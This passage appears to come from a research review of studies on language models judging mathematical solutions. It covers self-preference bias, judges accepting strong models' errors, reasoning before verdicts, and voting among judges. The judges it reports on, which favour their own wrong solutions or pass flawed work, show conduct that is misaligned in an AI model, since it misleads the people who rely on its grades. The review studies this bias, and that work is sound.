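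Lucky guesses may add to the effect. Gemma 2 2B scored 27% on AQUA-RAT, where random guessing among five options would give 20%, so some of its correct answers must come with bad arguments that a judge could reasonably reject.

Splitting the pairs with exactly one correct solution by whether the judge had solved the problem itself would help to separate the explanations. If accuracy still fell with the gap on problems the judge had solved, style would be the better explanation. Stephan and colleagues had the judges' own solutions and could have made this split, but they report only the overall relation.

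JudgeBench, a benchmark that Tan, Zhuang and colleagues published in 2024, draws both solutions in a pair from the same model, so a judge gains nothing by recognising which author is usually better. This doesn't control for whether the judge can solve the problem. It also restricts the benchmark to problems that the source model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The judge may still be able to recognise the wrong solution in other ways, for example because it is longer.

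Stephan and colleagues' self-pairings work in the same way. When both solutions came from Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B identified the correct one in 49.5% of verdicts, roughly midway between the extremes in the table and far below its 94.6% on the easiest pairing. Both explanations are consistent with this result. The judge could not rely on stylistic differences between models, but problems on which a model with 74% task accuracy gives two different answers are also likely to be hard for a judge with 47% task accuracy.

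### Predicting verdicts from wording

To support the style explanation, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts without assessing the mathematics. The classifiers used either word frequencies in the two solutions or sequences of five to thirteen parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on). They predicted between 69% and 76% of the verdicts, which Stephan and colleagues take as a sign that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning.

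The judges said "both correct" in 50% to 55% of cases, so the baseline of always predicting that verdict is right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four verdicts. The classifiers improved on the "both correct" baseline by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on the judge and the features.

Even that improvement doesn't show that the judges relied on style. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 72B write differently, and one of them is right much more often, so wording predicts correctness to some extent and would also help predict the verdicts of a judge that made no mistakes. The experiment also seems to have pooled the datasets, so a classifier could recognise a GSM8K problem from its vocabulary and guess that both solutions were correct. A better test would be to compare how well wording predicts the verdicts with how well it predicts which solutions are correct,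 or to rewrite a solution in another style and see whether the verdict changes.

### Choosing an answer or voting on it

If a judge can pick the right solution from a pair, then asking two models and keeping the solution the judge prefers should give better answers. Stephan and colleagues compared this with using the better of the two models for every problem. On average, keeping the judge's choice was better with two of the four large judges, by 0.9 points with Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.3 points with Llama 3.1 70B.

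In another experiment, the judge solved the problem itself instead of choosing between the two solutions, and a majority vote over the three answers determined the result. The judge's answer changes nothing if the two solvers agree, and it decides the vote if they disagree and it matches one of theirs. On average, choosing did not beat voting for any of the four judges, and voting was clearly better for both Qwen judges.

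This result bears directly on whether checking is easier than solving. The judge saw two worked solutions but did no better than it would have done by solving the problem without them. This would be expected if the judge mostly solves the problem itself and looks for a solution with the same answer. The judge may also have used the solutions but been misled by them as often as it was helped.

The judges' preference for the stronger model is less of a problem when the aim is to determine which of two models is better overall. The four large judges consistently picked more solutions from the better model, and the judges with seven to nine billion parameters did so for over 90% of the model pairs.

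### Four measures of self-preference

Chen and colleagues used eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own MATH500 solutions with those of the same seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-Small, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Earlier studies had often paired different judges with different models, which made the judges hard to compare.

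The paper defines four measures. In an invented example, a judge and an evaluatee answer 500 problems. Both are right on 200, both are wrong on 90, only the judge is right on 200, and only the evaluatee is right on 10. The judge chooses its own solution in 195 of the 200 cases where only it is right and in 71 of the 290 where both are right or both are wrong. Where only the evaluatee is right, the judge chooses its own solution in 9 cases and the evaluatee's in 1.

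| Measure | Pairs counted | What is measured | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | One-correct pairs | How often the judge chose the correct solution | 196/210 = 93% |
| Self-preference ratio | All pairs | How often the judge chose its own solution | 275/500 = 55% |
| Legitimate self-preference ratio | One-correct pairs in which the judge chose its own solution | How often that solution was correct | 195/204 = 96% |
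| Harmful self-preference propensity | One-correct pairs in which the judge's own solution was wrong | How often the judge chose it anyway | 9/10 = 90% |

Chen and colleagues calculated each measure separately for each of the seven evaluatees, then took the unweighted average. Across the eleven judges, judge accuracy correlated with task accuracy at 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Better solvers also chose their own solutions more often, with a correlation of 0.801 on MATH500. Chen and colleagues conclude that good solvers are generally good judges, and that strong models prefer their own solutions mostly because those solutions are correct.

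Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate judge, had values close to those in the invented example. It was right on 92.4% of one-correct pairs and chose its own solution in 55.2% of all pairs. When it chose its own solution in a one-correct pair, that solution was correct 97.3% of the time according to the full results. (The text gives 96.57%, but the table lists 96.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.) But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86.2% of the time.

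The last two percentages don't conflict, because they have different denominators. A model that is rarely wrong will have a high legitimate ratio almost regardless of how it judges. The harmful propensity covers only the few problems the model got wrong, so it is more relevant for anyone who wants a judge to notice its own mistakes.

The 86.2% should be interpreted cautiously, though, because there are few harmful cases. It is the average of 100% against each of five evaluatees, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five include the weakest models, which would seldom have been right when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong, so a few problems with one of them can count as much as all the cases with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also report that the harmful propensity rises with task accuracy. It goes from 57.5% for the smallest Qwen model to 86.2% for the largest, but the four Llama models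 stay between 29.5% and 39.4% with no clear trend.

The published tables are also inconsistent. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own solution over GPT-4o's in 1.2% of pairs, which is six problems. But its harmful propensity against GPT-4o is 36.3%, which requires at least 29 choices of its own solution, out of at least 80. So the two tables can't both be based on the same verdicts. Perhaps one allowed ties and the other forced a choice, since Qwen2.5-3B seems to have declared a tie almost every time. If ties had counted as misses throughout, as the paper's definition of judge accuracy requires, Qwen2.5-3B could not have reached the 54.1% accuracy used in the correlation.

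### A judge that always picks itself

A more basic limit of the design is that the judge's own solution is always in the pair. Imagine a judge that ignores the mathematics and always picks itself. Let its task accuracy be a and the evaluatee's be e, and suppose that they succeed independently. The judge alone is right on a share a(1 − e) of the problems and the evaluatee alone on a share (1 − a)e. On one-correct pairs, the judge's accuracy is therefore

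a(1 − e) / [a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e].

If the evaluatee solves half the problems, this equals a. The judge then scores 80% if it solves 80% of the problems, and 40% if it solves 40%. Other evaluatees shift the figures but keep the order:

| Evaluatee's task accuracy | Score of a judge that solves 40% | Score of a judge that solves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 7% | 31% |

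In a group of judges that always pick their own solution, task accuracy and judge accuracy would correlate strongly, even though none of them evaluates the solutions. Models tend to succeed on the same easy problems, which usually strengthens the effect. A judge that solves every problem the evaluatee solves, and some others, scores 100% by always picking its own solution.

This problem appears in the results for Qwen2.5-72B. Its harmful propensity was 100% against Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, meaning that it never chose the other model's solution when its own was wrong and the other was right. Its accuracy against these five models (92.4% to 98.8%) therefore can't be higher than if it had always chosen its own solution. Only the pairs with GPT-4o and Mistral-Small show any sign that it could recognise its own errors.

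The design therefore accounts for part of the 0.795 correlation, but it is hard to say how much without the verdicts for each problem. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only eleven judges, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.94.

Stephan and colleagues' MATH results provide a partial check, because each judge's own solutions appear in only eight of the 36 pairings. Across their eight judges, task accuracy has a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on pairs with one correct solution. That looks similar, but it drops to 0.48 without Gemma 2 2B, and with so few judges both estimates are very imprecise. Comparisons between individual judges are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B, which solves 21% of the problems, is a slightly better judge here than Qwen 2.5 7B, which solves 60%. Better solvers probably tend to be better judges of other models' work, but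 the relation appears weaker than Chen and colleagues' figure suggests.

### Replacing the judge's wrong solution

The harmful propensity has a related weakness. It looks only at problems that the judge got wrong, and on those a judge might choose the wrong solution whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with Chen and colleagues' judges, evaluatees and problems. (They cite a version of Chen and colleagues' paper from December 2025; the figures above are from the version of April 2025.)

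The experiment used problems that the judge had failed and the evaluatee had solved. It measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own wrong solution over the evaluatee's correct one, then the probability that it would vote for another model's wrong solution over the same correct one. If several other models had also failed the problem, the second probability was averaged over them. The difference between the two probabilities is the part of the judge's preference that depends on its having written the solution.

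| Judge | Probability of voting for its own wrong solution | Excess over other models' wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% | +12.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | +9.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
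| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% | −1.6 points |

The excess was negative for seven of the eleven judges (the paper's text counts only five). It was statistically significant only for the two largest Qwen models, and only the result for Qwen2.5-72B, which rests on 20 cases, would survive a correction for testing eleven judges at once. On MATH500, Chen and colleagues therefore mostly measured a tendency to choose wrong solutions to problems that the judge could not solve. On MMLU, by contrast, seven of the same eleven judges kept a significant preference for their own answers.

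Stephan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, as judge, almost always failed to recognise when Gemma 2 2B's solution was right and its own was wrong. One of Roytburg and colleagues' comparisons uses the same judge and evaluatee. The judge gave its own wrong solution a probability of 43.8%, and the probability was about five points higher when another model's wrong solution replaced it, so authorship doesn't seem to explain the failure that Stephan and colleagues found.

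The replacement test doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from hard problems or from a bias against weak models' writing. When the correct solution came from Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions a probability of 99.6% and other models' wrong solutions nearly 95%. It may have been unable to solve those problems, or Mistral-7B's solutions may have looked poor next to any alternative. Both explanations for Stephan and colleagues' results therefore remain possible, although self-preference looks less important than before.

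A judge may also choose its own solution because it would calculate the same answer again, rather than because of how the solution is written. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacements with the same wrong final answer. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, so agreement on the answer doesn't explain the excess in general.

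### Reasoning before the verdict

In the experiments described so far, Chen and colleagues' judges replied with a single letter. They repeated the test with five judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. They also used five models that DeepSeek had built on similar Llama and Qwen models and trained to reason at length, by imitating its reasoning model R1. The harmful propensity on MATH500 fell in every case:

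| Model | No reasoning | Short reasoning | DeepSeek version, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The first two columns are directly comparable because the same model judges the same solutions in both. The DeepSeek versions are different models that wrote their own solutions, so they failed on different problems. Their lower figures may be due to longer reasoning, other effects of their training, or an easier set of cases.

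Roytburg and colleagues did not find the benefit consistently. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong solutions a probability of 46.6%, only slightly less than the 49.7% without it. The gap between this probability and the one it gave other models' wrong solutions grew from 9.4 to 18.9 points. For Qwen2.5-14B the gap went from slightly negative to 18.4 points, while for Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 12.4 to 8.3. The number of cases also changed considerably between the two tests, from 29 to 148 for Qwen2.5-7B, so these differences may not be due to reasoning alone.

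Reasoning could plausibly increase the excess, because a judge that works through the problem again may repeat its original mistake and then prefer the solution with the same wrong answer. Reasoning would help on problems where the original mistake was a slip, but do harm where the judge has a stable misconception. Neither paper separates these two kinds of problem.

### Self-preference on tasks without a key

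Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference in 20 models, most of them newer than those in the mathematics experiments. They used 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests such as how to clean a showerhead easily, rather than verifiable tasks.

Yang and colleagues had no answer key, so they looked for pairs of equally good answers. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Yang and colleagues then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when both were by other models. Zero means no self-preference, and the results ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude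 Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were close to zero.

The method avoids the always-pick-yourself problem because the two answers are meant to be equally good. But it relies on two other judges, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, and some of the results for individual models look doubtful. When the answers differed greatly in quality, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better one in only 55% of pairs, and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 51%. For models this capable, such figures suggest that they had trouble with the required one-letter reply rather than with judging the answers. One Qwen3 model's overall self-preference of 0.124 is also hard to reconcile with its scores of at least 0.33 in each of the three categories that make up 86% of the prompts.

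The direction of the bias may also depend on the task and the method. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked answers to medical questions, and all of them favoured their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. This measure treats the other judges' ranking as correct, so a judge that was right to rank its own answer higher than the others did would also count as biased.

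## Grading single solutions across many judges and evaluatees

When a judge picks the wrong solution from a pair, it may have been misled by a strong model's writing or unable to solve the problem, and Stephan and colleagues' results fit both explanations. If the judge grades one solution at a time, a researcher can keep the problems the same and change only the model that wrote the solutions. Zhou and colleagues did this with fifteen models, each of which graded solutions from all fifteen.

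### Fifteen models in both roles

The models were GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The 2,347 problems came from eight collections. About a fifth came from MATH500, and the rest ranged from GSM8K's school word problems to olympiad questions. Most results pool all eight collections, so they describe competition-style mathematics in general rather than MATH500 alone.

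Each judge graded about 280,000 solutions, drawn as a balanced sample of eight from each model's 64 attempts at a problem. If a judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict, Zhou and colleagues counted the result as half an acceptance.

A problem's difficulty score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the fifteen models, so a high score means an easy problem. The problem about the sum of two primes scores 0.57, and the one about the two bags of coloured balls scores 0.075.

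Comparing evaluatees fairly takes more care, because a weak model's correct solutions come mostly from easy problems and a strong model's wrong solutions mostly from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared true positive rates (TPR) only on problems that every model had solved at least once, and true negative rates (TNR) only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They drew one solution per model for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

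### Errors by weak and strong models

TPR was above 0.7 for most judge-evaluatee pairs and approached 1 for the strongest evaluatees. TNR fell as evaluatees got stronger, by much more than TPR rose. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed this decline, which also appeared on general-knowledge questions and on logic puzzles in ordinary language.

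The matching removes every problem that the strongest model always solves, so the remaining problems are harder than the full MATH500 set. The 17% therefore doesn't mean that Qwen2.5-72B would miss five in six of Qwen3-32B's errors on the full set. The two evaluatees also differ in more than strength, since Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. Sharing a developer may exaggerate this contrast, but the decline across the other judges makes it unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

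Faulty labels could also contribute. The answer key or the answer checker is more likely to be at fault when a strong model disagrees with the key than when a weak one does. But this would have to happen very often to matter much. If a third of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong were actually correct, and the judge accepted all of those, a measured TNR of 0.17 would correspond to a true TNR of 0.25, which is still far below 0.68.

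### Why a strong model's errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make easily visible errors, while strong models make one early mistake and then reason correctly from it. Their main illustration is the primes problem, where the judge noticed Llama-3.1-8B's self-contradiction but not GPT-4o's missing case.

To test this on a larger scale, they had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and missing final answers. Stronger evaluatees made such errors in a smaller share of their wrong solutions.

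This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. A direct test would check whether judges rejected solutions with surface errors more often than other wrong solutions by the same model, but Zhou and colleagues did not report this. The detector, GPT-4.1-mini, is also a language model. If language models generally have trouble detecting mistakes in polished work, it would find fewer in strong models' solutions even if the mistakes were there.

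Planting errors avoids both problems, because the experimenter knows where the error is and can leave everything else alone. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes such an experiment on 720 solutions. One version changed only the final number, so it no longer followed from the working. V4-Flash accepted 18% of these solutions and Qwen3.6 accepted 34%. Another version also carried the same wrong value through the working. Acceptance rose to 25% and 54%, even though more of the mathematics was wrong. A wrong number in the middle of the working, with the final answer intact, had no measurable effect on any judge.

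So errors are harder to catch in a coherent solution, even when the problem and the author stay the same. The increases of 7 and 20 points are much smaller than the 51-point fall in Qwen2.5-72B's TNR, although planted errors may be a poor guide to the size of the effect. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a judge needs to be tested on the evaluatee's own mistakes, since it may catch random errors easily but miss the ones the evaluatee tends to make.

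Another way to see the influence of the working is to hide it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade a final answer alone, then the same answer with the evaluatee's reasoning. The judges replied at once, without working anything out in writing. On 500 GSM8K problems, of which Qwen3-8B had solved 94%, their figures imply the following rates:

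| Judge | Reasoning shown? | Judge accuracy | TPR | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | 72.6% | 73% | 18 of 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 94.0% | 99.6% | 2 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 66.0% | 66% | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 70.0% | 70% | 19 of 30 |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 21 points because it began accepting almost every answer. A program that accepted every answer would also have scored 94.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed much less, but it rejected about a third of the correct answers in both conditions. The weaker judges also accepted more answers on MATH500 once they saw the reasoning. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger evaluatee, every judge, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

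None of this rules out a different mechanism, in which the judge solves the problem itself and makes the same mistake as the evaluatee. Zhou and colleagues match by problem but not by wrong answer. Weak models' wrong answers may be scattered, while strong models' wrong answers cluster on one tempting value, such as 25/36 in the primes problem. If so, a judge that arrives at the same value will accept more of the strong models' errors, even if coherent writing doesn't influence it.

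### Hard problems and correct solutions

Judges often solve the problem themselves, which partly explains Zhou and colleagues' result on difficulty. They sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The true positive rate (TPR) rose steadily as problems got easier in every model family, while the true negative rate (TNR) had no consistent trend.

In Zhou and colleagues' case studies, judges worked out their own answer and compared it with the evaluatee's. On hard problems, a judge is more likely to get the answer wrong and so reject a correct solution, as GPT-4o did in the problem about the coloured balls. To see how common this was, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each difficulty level and had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

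This explanation does not account for about three fifths of the false rejections, and the analysis covers only one judge. It also counts such mistakes only in rejections, so it lacks a comparison group. GPT-4o may sometimes make the same mistakes and accept the solution anyway.

If a judge grades by comparing answers and its own answer is wrong, it will reject a correct solution, but it will also reject most wrong ones, because two wrong answers to an open question rarely coincide. A judge that only compared answers would therefore have a TPR near 0, a TNR near 1 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on problems beyond its ability. With three answer options, two wrong answers coincide half the time, so TNR drops to about 0.5 and balanced accuracy to about 0.25.

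Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on the hardest logic puzzles, some of which have three options, but never in mathematics. If judges only compared solutions with their own answers, the true negative rate would also rise as mathematics problems get harder, and it didn't. Judges probably check against their own answer on some problems and follow the evaluatee's argument on others.

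### When a better solver is a better judge

Averaged over all problems, judges' task accuracy and balanced accuracy were strongly and almost linearly related. This agrees with the correlation Chen and colleagues found in pairwise judging, and is better evidence because each judge's own solutions make up only one fifteenth of those it grades here.

The relation changes when the problems are split by difficulty. These are approximate values that Zhou and colleagues give for mathematics:

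| Difficulty score | Judges compared | Task accuracy on these problems | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.7 for both |
| 0.4–0.5 (medium) | A mid-range judge and Qwen3-32B | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.70 and 0.75 |
| 0.9–1.0 (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly 1.0 for both | About 0.1 apart |

On hard problems, gains in solving ability beyond a low level did little to improve judging. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best models solved too few of these problems for their ability to help. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship between solving and judging was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9, but the gain was still modest. In the table, 30 extra points of task accuracy came with about five extra points of balanced accuracy.

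Nearly every judge can solve easy problems, so task accuracy no longer distinguishes between judges, but some are clearly better than others at detecting another model's mistakes. This matters most for MATH500, which leading models now solve almost completely. A strong judge's score on the problems is a poor predictor of how well it will grade solutions to them, so a developer would have to measure its grading separately.

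The three patterns are based on only fifteen judges, and the scale produces some of the curvature. Task accuracy can't go above 1, so on easy problems the good judges cluster at the right edge of the graph, where any difference in grading looks like a sudden jump. The bend at a task accuracy of about 0.9 may therefore not reflect a real threshold in the models' abilities, though the practical point about easy problems still holds.

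### Reasoning models, a larger model and other prompts

The fifteen models wrote short explanations before their verdicts. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length first. TPR behaved as before. TNR still fell as evaluatees got stronger, though less steeply, and it now rose as problems got easier. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help a judge catch errors on problems it can solve, where the short-reasoning judges underused their ability.

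Qwen3-235B, more than three times the size of the largest open model in the main study, showed both original patterns. Qwen2.5-72B also showed them under two other prompts, one asking for a step-by-step check and the other telling the judge to solve the problem before grading. The second prompt should have helped in cases like the primes problem, but TNR still fell as evaluatees got stronger.

Measuring difficulty normally requires the answer key. Zhou and colleagues also estimated it without the key by sampling eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B and measuring how much they disagreed, using the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum. The score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. The results for difficulty and judge ability also held with this estimate.

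### What a judge gains as a filter

One use of such a judge is to throw away the solutions it rejects and keep the rest. With p as the evaluatee's task accuracy, the share of correct solutions among those that remain is

p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)].

For the weak evaluatee in the earlier example, with p = 0.40, a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.68, filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 66%. For the strong one, with p = 0.95 and a TNR of 0.17, it raises accuracy from 95% to just under 96%. The gain is smaller because the strong model has fewer errors to remove and the judge misses most of them.

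Zhou and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o as the filter. For each problem, they calculated the share of correct solutions among those GPT-4o accepted, or among all 64 if it rejected every one. On 181 fairly easy problems, with difficulty scores between 0.7 and 0.8, filtering cut Gemma2-9B's gap to Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, a reduction of about three quarters. The gain was smaller over all the mathematics problems, where filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of a weaker and a stronger model.

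On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o alone solved 95.2%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, solved 93.8% alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its solutions. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge for text) for grading and 482 for solving. A cheap solver with an expensive judge can therefore match the expensive model, although here the cheap solver was nearly as accurate without the judge.

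Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge made little difference on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, or with strong evaluatees. In those cases, neither judge improved accuracy by more than about ten points. GPT-4o, the stronger judge, was worth its higher cost when weaker evaluatees attempted problems of intermediate difficulty.

A filter can treat one kind of error as worse than the other. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a judge for systems in which many AI agents build on one another's lemmas. A false lemma can invalidate later results that depend on it, so the designers aim for the highest possible true negative rate (TNR) while keeping false rejections below a small fixed limit.

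### Judges from 2026

Zhou and colleagues' strongest judge was GPT-4o, which is now old, and the closest tests of newer models use harder material than MATH500. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checks GPT-5.5's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, through a dialogue. GPT-5.5 answered 61% of 89 mathematics questions correctly. Of the answers that passed the check, 76.7% were correct, compared with 27.6% of the rest. TPR and TNR can be calculated from these figures.

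*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives TPR and TNR for models that grade proofs:

| Judge | Material graded | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5's answers, Humanity's Last Exam | 85% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs, AdvancedMathBench | 94% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | Proofs, AdvancedMathBench | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proofs, AdvancedMathBench | 96% | 38% |

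The first TNR was measured on only 35 wrong answers, so its margin of error is about 16 points. Even so, judges much stronger than those Zhou and colleagues used still accept most correct work and a large share of incorrect work. GPT-5.5 is the exception, with a better TNR, but it rejects a fifth of the valid proofs.

These results don't show whether TNR still falls as the evaluatee improves, because neither benchmark compares weak and strong evaluatees on the same problems. A full replication would need current models as both judges and evaluatees, as well as problems that even the best of them sometimes get wrong, and MATH500 has few of those.

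### Small judges that see the key

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion about evaluatees in *SLMJURY*. They tested sixteen small judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on solutions by Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The judges tended to be more accurate on the stronger model's solutions, by less than one point for Qwen3-14B, one of the best judges, and by five to eight points for LLaMA-3.2-1B, the worst.

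Laddha and colleagues measured raw accuracy, which depends on how many solutions are correct. On MATH, Qwen2.5-32B solved 77.4% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B solved 49.5%. Over all eight of their datasets, which also cover science and everyday reasoning, the figures come to about 78% and 58%. If a judge has the same TPR and TNR on both evaluatees, its accuracy on the two will differ by

(difference in task accuracy) × (TPR − TNR).

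With a 20-point difference in task accuracy, a TPR 25 to 40 points above the TNR is enough to produce LLaMA-3.2-1B's difference of five to eight points. That is an ordinary bias towards accepting solutions, and it would have this effect even if the stronger model's solutions were no easier to grade. Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference to correct solutions being easier to verify than wrong ones, which also means a higher TPR than TNR. They don't report TPR and TNR for each evaluatee, so their data can't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding.

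Qwen3-14B's figures suggest a small effect in the direction Zhou and colleagues found. For the three best judges, 60% to 65% of errors were wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Combined with an accuracy of 89.5%, this implies a TPR of about 0.94 and a TNR of about 0.79. If these rates were the same for both evaluatees, Qwen3-14B's accuracy would be about three points higher on the stronger one. The actual difference was under one point, which implies that it graded the stronger model slightly worse in some respect. The calculation is too rough to be strong evidence.

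The larger difference between the studies is the task. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer and told them to compare only the final answers and ignore the reasoning. This is answer matching, so a coherent but wrong argument shouldn't affect the grade. The best judges agreed with the automatic labels on about 94% of MATH solutions, but this is little evidence of how well they would grade without the correct answer.

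The labels may also be unreliable. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the best judges from the Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%, however long they reasoned. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that HellaSwag requires, but a more plausible cause is that the program extracting the evaluatees' answers mislabelled about a fifth of them. Judges need no common sense to compare an evaluatee's letter with the correct one, and different models are unlikely to reach nearly the same score by chance.

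### Quick verdicts

Laddha and colleagues compared a one-word verdict, with a limit of ten tokens, with a verdict after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Thirteen judges could do both. On mathematics the quick verdict was more accurate for eight of them. Some of the results on MATH:

| Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Phi-4 | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 93.3% | 90.9% |
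| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.5% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 42.8% | 58.6% |

Seven of the eight judges that did better with a quick verdict on MATH did so by less than 2.5 points. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B. According to Laddha and colleagues, the extra errors it made when reasoning first came mainly from solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where it followed the evaluatee's steps and neglected the comparison. The five judges that did better with reasoning gained between 5 and 16 points, and all were small models that had done comparatively badly without it.

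The result makes sense for answer matching, which takes little reasoning, but it doesn't carry over to grading without a key. In that setting, Chen and colleagues' judges favored their own wrong solutions less often after writing out their reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues' reasoning models became better at catching errors on easier problems. In Laddha and colleagues' own data, the advantage reverses outside mathematics. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 71.4% to 94.6%.

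### Debate and voting among judges

Laddha and colleagues tested whether several judges could correct one another's mistakes. Three judges gave separate verdicts and, if they disagreed, read one another's arguments and reconsidered for up to five rounds. All seven debates with the full token limit were less accurate than their best member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B at different levels of randomness reached 87.0%, against 87.8% for one copy, and the best mixed group reached 84.5% although it included the same model. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the Qwen3-4B copies disagreed at first, the copy that had been right switched to the wrong verdict after reading arguments for it.

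Voting did no harm but hardly helped. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. They explain this with a standard formula for the variance of the average error of K judges,

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K,

where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks in proportion to K. If the judges always err together, ρ is 1 and extra judges add nothing. In this experiment faulty labels would have the same effect, since no panel can outvote a label that is wrong.

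Larger judges also share errors, including on tasks other than answer matching. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a result that nine frontier judges provide only about two effective votes. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

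## Experiments on similarity between judge and evaluatee

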